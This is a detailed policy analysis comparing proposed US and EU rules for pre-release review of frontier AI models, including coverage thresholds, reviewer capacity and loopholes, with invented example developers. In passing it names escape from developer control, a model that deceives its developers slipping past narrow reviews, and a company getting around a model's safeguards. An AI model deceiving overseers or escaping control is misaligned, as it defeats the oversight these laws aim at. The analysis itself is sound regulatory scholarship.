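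Anthropic's draft bill has a similar structure but makes it harder for the government to act. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. To halt a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. According to Baker Botts, it would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on about the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The bill omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

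Baker Botts presents the draft bill as putting Anthropic's June framework into legal form, but the burden of proof seems to have shifted to the government. An aircraft maker must satisfy the regulator before its airliner can fly, whereas under the draft a developer could release a model unless the government convinced a judge in time. The draft would also probably have prevented the administration from suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 by directive in June, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection.

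| Proposal | Who reviews | Must release wait? | Who can stop it? | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes, for up to 60 days | NSA, through recommendations that generally bind the developer | The developer may release the model |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Yes, until the evaluation ends or the deadline passes | Nobody | The developer may release the model |
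| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifier | No | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | Release does not depend on the verifier |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | No | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release does not depend on the evaluators |

In May, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to pass a security review to be eligible for government contracts, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Losing contracts would mainly hurt companies that sell heavily to the government. The group also asked Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department.

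Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government has set up a federal safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Disclosure and audits are not approval

California, New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier AI, which impose duties on developers but don't require them to get a reviewer's approval before release.

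California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so in the report and release the model the same day. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks and incident reports, but the reports are due within 72 hours.

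OpenAI's blueprint presents these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of a consensus, which it says Congress should adopt nationally. The minimum federal duties it lists include developers' own risk evaluations, transparency reports, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a yearly independent third-party audit. It treats a formal role for CAISI as something Congress would have to add to the state laws.

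Khan points out that the yearly audit in OpenAI's list would test whether a company had followed its own framework. The auditor would not check whether the company's public reports were complete, or whether it had good reason to redact parts of them. Khan suggests that developers also file confidential, unredacted versions with a regulator.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that only very large developers would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their safety practices were adequate. Suppose Calder, the invented developer of Heron, promises in its framework to run one round of cyber tests on each model. The auditor would check that Calder ran the tests, while the verifier could object that one round was not enough. Neither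 would have to decide whether Heron may be released on 1 June.

Audits and reports can still reveal a careless company and give courts and lawmakers evidence to use. Congress could lose some of that evidence if it replaced state laws too early. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsor's summary names all three state laws among those it would displace. The commentary also regrets the loss of whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. An employee could report a danger through the bill's confidential channel, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

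Khan warned in June that Congress might override state law before the federal system worked. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write rules for frameworks and verifiers, and developers at least a year to publish frameworks, so there is a real risk of a gap in regulation. Trahan's November version would reduce that risk because stricter state laws would stay in force.

### A reviewer that cannot keep up

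The American AI Security Act and OpenAI's blueprint both allow a model to be cleared when the time for review runs out. How many models would go unreviewed depends on the reviewer's workload.

Suppose that seven models arrive at the start of every 30-day period and the reviewer can finish four in that time, always taking the one that has waited longest. A model leaves the queue only when it passes review or, if the law allows, when its time runs out.

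With a firm 30-day limit, the reviewer finishes four of the first seven models, and the developers of the other three release them unreviewed. This repeats every 30 days. After 360 days, the reviewer has examined 48 of 84 models and missed the other 36, or 43%.

If the reviewer can take a 30-day extension whenever it needs one, no model escapes review in the first period, because the three leftover models stay in review. In the second period, the reviewer spends most of its time on those three and finishes only one of the seven new arrivals, so the other six go into extension. In the third period, it finishes four of those six, and the other two run out of time. From the fourth period on, three models escape review every 30 days, as they did without the extension.

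If release must wait until the review is complete, no model is released unreviewed, but the queue grows by three every period. A model submitted after 360 days has 36 others ahead of it. The reviewer completes four reviews per period, so it needs another 270 days before it can start on the new model.

| Time elapsed | Reviewed under any rule | Released unreviewed, 30-day limit | Released unreviewed, 30 days plus 30 | Waiting, if release must wait |
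|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 | 3 | 0, with 3 still in review | 3 |
| 60 days | 8 | 6 | 0, with 6 still in review | 6 |
| 90 days | 12 | 9 | 2, with 7 still in review | 9 |
| 360 days | 48 | 36 | 29, with 7 still in review | 36 |

With the extension, seven fewer models go out unreviewed over the year, but only because those seven are still in review when the year ends. Developers also wait up to twice as long. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension as one way to fix OpenAI's plan. That would achieve very little in this example. Khan's other suggestion, to match funding to the number of evaluations, would help a great deal, because a reviewer that could finish seven models per period would keep up under all three rules.

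Extensions are useful when the reviewer has enough capacity overall but models arrive unevenly. If the reviewer can finish seven models per period, and ten arrive in one period and four in the next, a strict 30-day limit lets three through unreviewed and then leaves the reviewer with spare time. With an extension, the reviewer finishes all fourteen.

The example treats all models alike, but a sensible reviewer could start with those that seem most dangerous and let minor ones through without review. That would make automatic clearance at the deadline considerably safer, provided the danger was visible before testing. But the models that most need outside testers are often those whose abilities have surprised their own developers.

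Khan counts only about five frontier developers, but there could still be seven models to review every 30 days if a law often required fresh reviews. Gottheimer's bill covers substantially modified models as well as new ones. The FRONTIER Act uses the same term to decide when a developer must make new disclosures. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. If a review law used a definition this broad, each model could need review several times a year. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for re-evaluation, partly because it wants to release improvements gradually.

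A developer could try to avoid a thorough review by submitting its model when the reviewer was busiest. Several companies submitting before the holidays could have the same effect without planning it. A reviewer under pressure might declare submissions incomplete to stop the review period from starting. To limit such tactics, the law would need to specify exactly what a developer must hand over.

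A regime need not apply the same rule to every model. If a late review finds something serious, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though damage may already have occurred, but it cannot withdraw published weights. So there is a good argument for letting a hosted model be released once the review deadline passes, but making the release of weights wait until the review is finished, at least for the most capable models. A developer of open models would understandably object that this put it at a disadvantage.

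### The case for compulsory review

Sexton's argument for compulsory review begins with the point that a developer can leave any voluntary scheme whenever it likes. Gottheimer similarly argues, on national security grounds, that the government ought to examine powerful models before anyone deploys them and cannot rely on companies to volunteer.

But Sexton also argues that the lack of a compulsory process has already led to arbitrary government. Another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and alerted administration officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government then suspended access to the model, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had changed to make the model safe. According to Sexton, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, yet the government treated it very differently. He asks whether officials would have reacted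 the same way to a similar warning about an OpenAI model.

This is a strong argument because it gives even a developer that dislikes regulation a reason to want a statute. The government can already stop a model, so a law could at least require officials to use the same tests for every company and explain their decisions. But a law that added compulsory review without limiting the older powers would leave developers subject to both.

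Sexton wants reviewers to ask "Is this model safe to release?" about every new frontier model, and wants any model that fails the review kept off the market. The reviewers could be either CAISI or licensed private verifiers. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first, and a decision to block a model would be reversible where possible.

He supports this with a comparison to cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which he says the United States vets before they reach the public. The comparison with cars does not work well, because American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and the government does not approve each model before sale. Medicines are a closer match, though they are also the standard example of slow approval.

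### Staffing and delay

CAISI would need to grow a great deal before it could review every frontier model. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million a year and calls for at least $100 million; the Associated Press has put the budget at $10 million. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that an earlier draft of the Obernolte and Trahan legislation would have authorised $100 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about resources for that Act.

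Even $100 million might not be enough. Khan expects the main shortages to be in expert staff, whom the industry pays far more than the government does, and in secure computers for classified work. The faster hiring rules OpenAI proposes would not close that pay gap. Many of the best candidates would come from the companies under review, so the office would need rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon new hires could examine their former employer's models.

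Khan notes that hardly any private organisations are qualified to verify frontier models today, so relying on them may not solve the staffing problem. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many cases for officials to handle. With about five frontier developers, a government team might be quicker to set up and more independent of the companies. Khan accepts that demand could grow as developers produce more versions and use more of them internally, so government and private verifiers may well end up sharing the work.

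Delay is a separate objection, because even a well-staffed agency can be slow. Sexton acknowledges that new frontier models appear within months, while the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, can take years to act. A legal deadline prevents delays of that length. But if developers may release a model once the deadline passes without a decision, the deadline weakens the guarantee of review that made compulsion attractive. Congress can have both a short wait and a complete review only if it pays for enough reviewers and keeps paying as the number of models grows.

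Early access for defenders would reduce the harm from waiting, at least for cyber risks, but it would do little for a scientist who wants to use the model for research during the review.

### Political misuse

A government that can block unsafe models can also block a model to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Sexton recognises that giving release decisions to the executive branch would invite interference, and that future administrations could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety.

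Licensed private verifiers offer some insulation, but not much under the FRONTIER Act, since the commerce secretary makes the final decision. They also have a conflict of interest, because the developers they assess pay them. To address this, the bill's licensing rules would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

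Anthropic's draft protects better against political misuse because it requires a judge's order. Courts can demand evidence and are harder for a president to pressure. But a judge would need to understand technical and perhaps classified evidence quickly, and the government would have to show that a disaster was foreseeable and near. Even if a model were dangerous, the government might not be able to prove this before its release. A possible compromise would let officials pause a release for a few days on their own authority and require a court order for anything longer.

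### Weak tests

The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers do not yet know how to measure some of the dangers. According to Khan, researchers have no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control over a model, although both are central to OpenAI's plan. They have not even agreed on how to evaluate cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. A poor compulsory test could block a harmless model or, perhaps worse, give the public false confidence in a dangerous one.

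OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop better methods with the companies. Some cooperation is unavoidable because much of the expertise is inside those companies. But Khan warns that firms could end up shaping the tests they have to pass, and that a neutral law with benchmarks written by industry would in effect be "an industry regime". Khan's remedy is to publish the methods, have independent experts validate them, and leave the final wording to the public body.

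Gottheimer's bill partly avoids the problem by concentrating on cyber threats and weapons, where government agencies have knowledge that companies lack. But this means a model that deceives its developers or escapes their control could pass the review if it had no dangerous capabilities in the areas the NSA examines.

Another answer is to phase in compulsory review. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that testing start as voluntary and become mandatory once the tests have proved reliable. OpenAI's blueprint proposes a similar sequence, but makes the change depend on CAISI having enough expertise and capacity. Phasing in review would give testers time to learn from their mistakes before test results determine whether a company can sell its product.

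Someone would still have to decide when the tests were good enough. If the law set no date for compulsory review to begin, developers could delay it by continuing to find faults in the tests, and Congress could postpone it indefinitely by underfunding the reviewer. A fixed date would prevent this but might arrive before the tests were ready. The law could limit both risks by setting separate dates for separate dangers, starting with cyber capabilities, where testers can at least observe whether an attack succeeds. It could also require an independent panel to explain publicly any recommendation to postpone.

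## Deciding which models and developers are covered, and which are exempt

Even the strictest review law doesn't apply to a developer whose model falls outside its definitions. Most existing texts define coverage by the amount of computing power used to train a model and the size of the company. Others base it on the model's capabilities or let an official decide which models are covered.

Which models and developers should be covered is still unsettled, even in places that already have a law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the choice of companies among the questions California faces in carrying out SB 53. The law also requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, those recommendations should aim for tests that are simpler, determine coverage earlier, and can be verified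 by someone other than the developer.

| Text | Test of the model | Test of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ training operations | None |
| California's SB 53 and, in substance, the New York and Illinois laws | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
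| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

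The California figures come from the copy of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares an earlier federal draft with the three state laws and finds that they define frontier models and large developers in much the same way. The FRONTIER Act figures come from the bill as introduced in July.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of basic calculations, or operations, used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the American threshold is ten times higher. Schwab and colleagues report that, according to published estimates, neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere has trained a model above California's threshold.

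A developer has to budget for computing power before training, so under a compute test it knows early whether a model will be covered. Outsiders can make rough estimates, but they usually need the company's records to be sure. The test also applies regardless of the model's intended use.

The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures the effort put into training, and the effort needed for a given result keeps falling. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a certain level of hacking ability to a third every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and an American law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would lead to more unremarkable models being trained with enough compute to exceed the threshold. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that pose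 little danger and misses more dangerous ones.

Another problem with the AI Kill Switch Act's test is that $100 million buys more computing as cloud prices fall, so the threshold, measured in computing, rises without anyone deciding to raise it.

The texts also differ in what computing power they count. California and the FRONTIER Act include later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Neither definition mentions the computing power a large model uses to generate training data for a smaller one, a common way to make small models more capable. A recital to the EU's AI Act does include generating such data.

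### Revenue and spending

Coverage tests based on a company's characteristics are mainly meant to spare small firms. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, says that tying coverage to research and development spending focuses the bill on a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone.

Revenue is easy to check for a listed company and gives some idea of how many people use its products. But a start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable system before it has much revenue. Regulators could identify such a company much earlier by its spending, although private companies rarely publish a breakdown and accountants can disagree about what counts as AI research. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by counting AI spending regardless of how a company treats it for accounting or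 tax purposes.

Fixed dollar thresholds gradually cover more companies as the industry grows and prices rise. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested possible thresholds of about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending. The company's later framework (Anthropic, 2026) raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, adjusted for inflation, and kept $1 billion for research. It also counts only revenue from AI, whereas California counts all of a company's revenue. California's version is simpler to verify, because a company that puts AI into its search engine or office software has a lot of freedom to decide how much of its revenue comes from AI.

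Whether a developer must meet one financial test or both can matter as much as the figures. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer that trains above the compute line is covered if it meets either the revenue test or the spending test. The FRONTIER Act requires both. California's law and the FRONTIER Act also have a basic category of "frontier developer", which depends only on compute and brings fewer duties. The earlier federal draft had a revenue test even for that category, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

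### Measured capability and designation

A capability threshold would cover a small model that can do something dangerous and leave out a huge one that cannot. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified cyber benchmark for this. Anthropic suggests that a law based on compute might add a capability test later, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

With a capability threshold, someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs full review, and testers may miss an ability that users later discover. The threshold also misses any danger for which no test exists. The level of danger that worries a government may stay the same for years, but the tests go out of date quickly, because a test no longer separates dangerous models from the rest once every new model passes it. One sensible arrangement is to give a short screening test to every model above a low compute threshold,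 and fully review only those that do well on it.

A regulator can designate individual models that a fixed formula would miss. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can place a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the stricter tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its benchmark results and whether at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

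A regulator can designate only the models it knows about, and it usually does so late, because business users and public benchmark scores exist only after release. Designation also lets officials single out a company they dislike. Published criteria and a right of appeal reduce that risk but slow the process.

The other thresholds also need updating. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common solution in which Congress writes a general definition and an agency fills in and updates the technical details. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal that would leave Congress more control, because the energy secretary could change the bill's 10²⁶ threshold only if Congress approved by joint resolution.

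The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to review the bill's threshold figures at least every two years, but only to decide whether to increase them. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, officials must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the bill doesn't give officials the power to do so. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and Anthropic proposes a review every year.

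### Rebutting the EU presumption

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU market. Article 52 of the AI Act lets the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, argue that the model does not carry this risk.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that a planned model will cross it. The provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notice that the model, despite its training compute, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the stricter tier. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

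The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the natural evidence is test results showing that a model falls well short of them. For example, a company might have spent most of its computing power teaching a model dozens of rarely supported languages and ended up with a system that reasons poorly. Good safeguards seem a weaker argument, because they can fail or be removed while the capability remains. A provider that applies before training is finished can offer only forecasts, and the Commission could reasonably ask to see the finished model.

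No provider is publicly known to have succeeded, but a success might attract little attention. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk but need not explain why a model is missing from it. If the Commission published a short summary of each argument it accepted, outsiders could check whether it treats companies alike.

Rebuttal is harder to abuse than an opt-out because a provider can't leave just by choosing to. It also corrects for an ageing compute threshold, since as ordinary models pass 10²⁵, more providers should be able to show that theirs are nowhere near the frontier. If many did, the Commission would have good reason to raise the threshold.

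### Four developers

Calder, the invented company from earlier examples, is a large laboratory about to release its model Heron. Marlow is a well-funded start-up with little revenue. Tarn publishes its model's weights. Finch licenses Heron from Calder and adapts it for security companies.

| | Calder | Marlow | Tarn | Finch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴, added to Heron |
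| Revenue last year | $8 billion | $20 million | $150 million | $900 million |
| AI spending last year | $12 billion | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $50 million |
| Revenue over 36 months | $14 billion | $30 million | $300 million | $2 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | $25 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $120 million |
| Passes a test of dangerous cyber capability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

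On the day each company releases its new model, the thresholds give these results.

| Threshold | Calder | Marlow | Tarn | Finch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| California, large developer | Covered | Not covered: revenue | Not covered: compute and revenue | Not covered: its own compute |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Covered | Not covered: revenue | Not covered: compute | Not covered: spending |
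| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Covered, through spending | Not covered: revenue and spending | Probably not covered |
| Cyber capability | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Designation | If named | If named | If named | If named |

Marlow has trained a model almost as large as Heron, yet California and the FRONTIER Act place Marlow in the basic category because it has few customers. Removing the revenue test from the FRONTIER Act would move Marlow out of that category without burdening small firms, since few of them spend $1 billion on AI in three years.

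Tarn is the more worrying case. Anyone can download its model, which has dangerous cyber skills. California's large-developer rule and the FRONTIER Act don't cover it because it was trained with too little compute, and Anthropic's framework doesn't cover it because Tarn earns and spends too little. The EU's rules do cover it because they set a low compute threshold and apply no test to the company, but this means they also cover models like Marlow's that turn out to be poor at hacking.

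Only a capability test or a designation would cover Finch. Exempting Finch under the other rules may be acceptable if a reviewer has already examined Heron, and if Calder's licence limits what Finch can do with it. The exemption is much harder to accept if Finch's changes made the model good at attacking networks.

### Models that stay inside the company

California's law and the FRONTIER Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not trigger the report developers must publish with a new model. The usual reasons for exempting internal use are that fewer people can misuse an internal model and that staff try new versions all the time. The July break-in at Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can still harm outsiders.

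The FRONTIER Act narrows the gap in other ways. It would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and would require the outside verifiers of very large developers to also consider internal use. Anthropic would have developers include internal models in their six-monthly risk reports if those models are substantially riskier than the ones they serve to customers.

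The EU's position is less clear. A recital to the AI Act says that the Act's duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A regime could avoid this confusion by basing the review requirement on what staff let a model do. For example, Calder might be free to experiment with Heron in a sealed environment but need a review before letting it act on the open internet.

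A related exception covers models that a developer gives to third parties primarily for development or evaluation. Without it, a company might have to publish its report before outside testers could begin the work the report is supposed to describe. But Calder could call 200 early customers "evaluation partners" and let them use Heron in their businesses for months. Drafters could limit the exception to named testers who may use the model only for testing, and set an end date.

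### Open weights and research

Supporters of an exemption for open-weight models point out that outsiders can study these models freely, and that universities and small companies can use them without depending on a few large suppliers. The developer also can't monitor people who run their own copies, so some ordinary duties make little sense. But an exemption leaves an obvious gap, because release is irreversible and users can remove the safeguards.

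None of the main texts exempts open-weight models altogether. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk. In California's law and the FRONTIER Act, letting third parties copy or modify a model counts as deployment. Open-weight developers can still fall outside the rules where coverage depends on company revenue, since a firm that gives away its main product may earn very little from it. A rule could therefore ignore revenue whenever a developer plans to publish the weights of a model above the compute threshold.

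The AI Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This protects laboratories that build models to study how they work and have no product to sell. Few universities could afford to train a model with anything near 10²⁵ operations, so the exclusion matters most for companies. Marlow, for example, could call its first model a "research preview" while thousands of people used it every day. The word "solely" should keep such a model from qualifying, provided the regulator judges it by how people use it rather than by its label.

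### Modified and derived models

Review would become unworkable if every adjusted version of a model counted as a new model. Companies like Finch adapt existing models in large numbers, usually to handle legal documents or answer customers' questions.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies a model with systemic risk becomes responsible for the result as its provider if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For Heron, one third is 10²⁶ operations, and Finch used a hundredth of that. The rule is predictable, but it is a poor guide to danger because fine-tuning a model to ignore its safeguards takes very little compute.

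California reaches a similar result with a different test. It covers a person who has used, or intends to use, the required compute to train a model, and Finch has done neither. The FRONTIER Act is less clear about whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward a later developer's total. If it did, a two-person firm that spent a weekend fine-tuning a large open model could be classed as a frontier developer. A better rule would exempt most adaptations but require a new review when someone removes safeguards or trains a model specifically for a dangerous field.

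### Falling outside by timing

California counts revenue from the previous calendar year, so if Marlow releases a model in January and earns $2 billion by December, it does not become a large developer until the following January.

The FRONTIER Act recalculates its totals on the first day of every month. Suppose Marlow starts earning $10 million a month on 1 June. Ignoring any older income that drops out of the 36-month window, its total passes $50 million by 1 September. It then has 90 days to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, so the model could be on sale for six months before either is in place.

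The AI Kill Switch Act has the largest gap of this kind. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers an operator only if the operator earned $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt every new system, including Heron, on its release day unless regulators treated the system as a continuation of an older one.

Spending tests reduce the problem because developers spend the money before the model is ready. Covering developers from the start of training also helps. California does this by including anyone who has begun training a model and intends to pass the threshold. Intentions are hard to prove, but there are usually records of chip orders and cloud contracts. A developer that stops just below 10²⁶, releases the model and then resumes training gains little, because the later training counts towards the total.

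### Falling outside by corporate structure

A group could try to avoid coverage by putting its model in one company and its revenue in another. California prevents this by adding up the revenue of all companies under common control, whether control is direct or through intermediaries. The FRONTIER Act also adds up affiliates' revenue and spending, but it defines affiliates only by control through an intermediary. Taken literally, that leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court might well treat this as a drafting error, but adding "directly or indirectly" would remove the doubt.

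Splitting the training is harder to prevent. One Calder subsidiary could train a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and another could add 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The finished model would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, but neither subsidiary would have reached the 10²⁶ threshold itself. A law can prevent this by combining the compute of affiliates, and of unrelated companies working to a common plan. It can do so without counting toward Finch's total the training that Calder did long before the two had any dealings.

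Ownership records would help officials spot such arrangements. The FRONTIER Act would require each privately held large developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the developers that had filed, so rivals and journalists could see who was missing. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company with a billion-dollar AI budget could easily pay.

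### Calling a new model an update

Calder might release a far more capable system as "Heron 1.1" and argue that the reviewer had already examined Heron. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification would help Calder, because it depends on how a model is deployed. More training could make Heron much better at hacking without changing how customers use it. The bill requires the Commerce Department to write more detailed criteria within 180 days, and these could include changes in capability. Until then, the developer would describe in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

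Anthropic's proposal is harder to avoid by renaming a model. A developer would have to publish a new system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, when it releases for general access a model that is materially more capable in a listed risk area than any it has deployed before. It would also need a new card if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability.

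A developer could still avoid this by making many small improvements, none of them material on its own. Calder could release ten versions of Heron, each slightly better than the last, and never need a new system card. For pre-deployment review, each new version should therefore be compared with the last one an outside reviewer examined, so that small gains add up until they trigger another review.

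## Lighter routes: what they offer and on what conditions

A developer whose model is covered may still avoid full review if the regime offers a lighter route. The term can refer to two arrangements. In the first, the law requires full review of every covered model by default but lets developers apply for a lighter one. In the second, the law requires no review but rewards developers that volunteer for a modest one, for example with protection in court. The two can look identical from outside because a private verifier might read the same documents and issue the same certificate under both.

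Whether full review is the default or optional makes a difference when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, hires a verifier to check its model Heron, and the verifier cannot tell whether Heron's safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Heron goes to full review if that is the default, because Calder has failed to make its case. If review is optional, Calder loses the reward but can release Heron the next day.

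The default also determines who has to give reasons. When full review is the default, a developer that wants an easier procedure must justify the request, and the official who grants it may have to defend that decision after an accident. When review is optional, a developer can decline it without explanation. The same certificate can therefore weaken a strict regime but improve one that previously had no review.

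### Europe: one set of duties, two ways to show compliance

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request, turns these duties into detailed steps. Signing it is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a placeholder until technical standards exist, which could take three years or more.

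Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, but under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The main benefit is a more predictable relationship with the regulator. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and will trust them more because they are open about what they do.

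A provider that declines to sign the Code must show compliance by other adequate means. The Commission expects it to report its measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the provider operates.

A company that signs the EU's code of practice commits to particular procedures and to showing the AI Office documents it might prefer to keep private. If it declines, it can devise its own methods, but officials may find them inadequate. It can also sign only some chapters, as xAI did, but it loses the benefits for any chapter it leaves out. Signatories can withdraw at any time, though their duties under the AI Act remain.

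Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that two lawyers at William Fry question how voluntary the Code is. They note that the regulator can treat signatories who fall short as acting in good faith, and support them instead of penalising them. That is a real advantage, although the Commission justified this leniency partly by the few weeks between the Code's publication in July 2025 and the start of the duties. The extra questions for non-signatories are easier to defend because the regulator has less information about them, but they would become a punishment if officials kept asking after they had the answers they needed.

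The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission says that the office's first choice is still technical compliance dialogues, in which officials discuss a provider's practices with it, and that the office may use its formal powers when these are not enough. It can then demand documents, obtain access to a model, and require a provider to reduce risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Calder, with revenue of $8 billion, the limit would be about $240 million. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, dates the office's first use of its powers to 24 August.

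These powers apply to both signatories and non-signatories. They include commissioning independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the AI Office decides when to use them, and may do so only after release. Signing is more demanding when it comes to testing before release, because the Code contains the clearest European duty to arrange outside testing at that stage. A provider that doesn't sign could argue that its own staff's tests satisfy the Act.

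### What signatories do before release

A signatory starts with a framework that describes how it manages systemic risk. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation.

During development, the company runs light checks, such as automated tests, at points it has chosen in advance. Before release, it must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse earlier work that still fits the model.

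The results go into a model report, which the signatory must write before placing the model on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office should have it by the release date. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the company sends an interim version without delay. Calder could therefore release Heron on 1 June and deliver the complete report three weeks later. The AI Office does not approve the report or clear the model before release.

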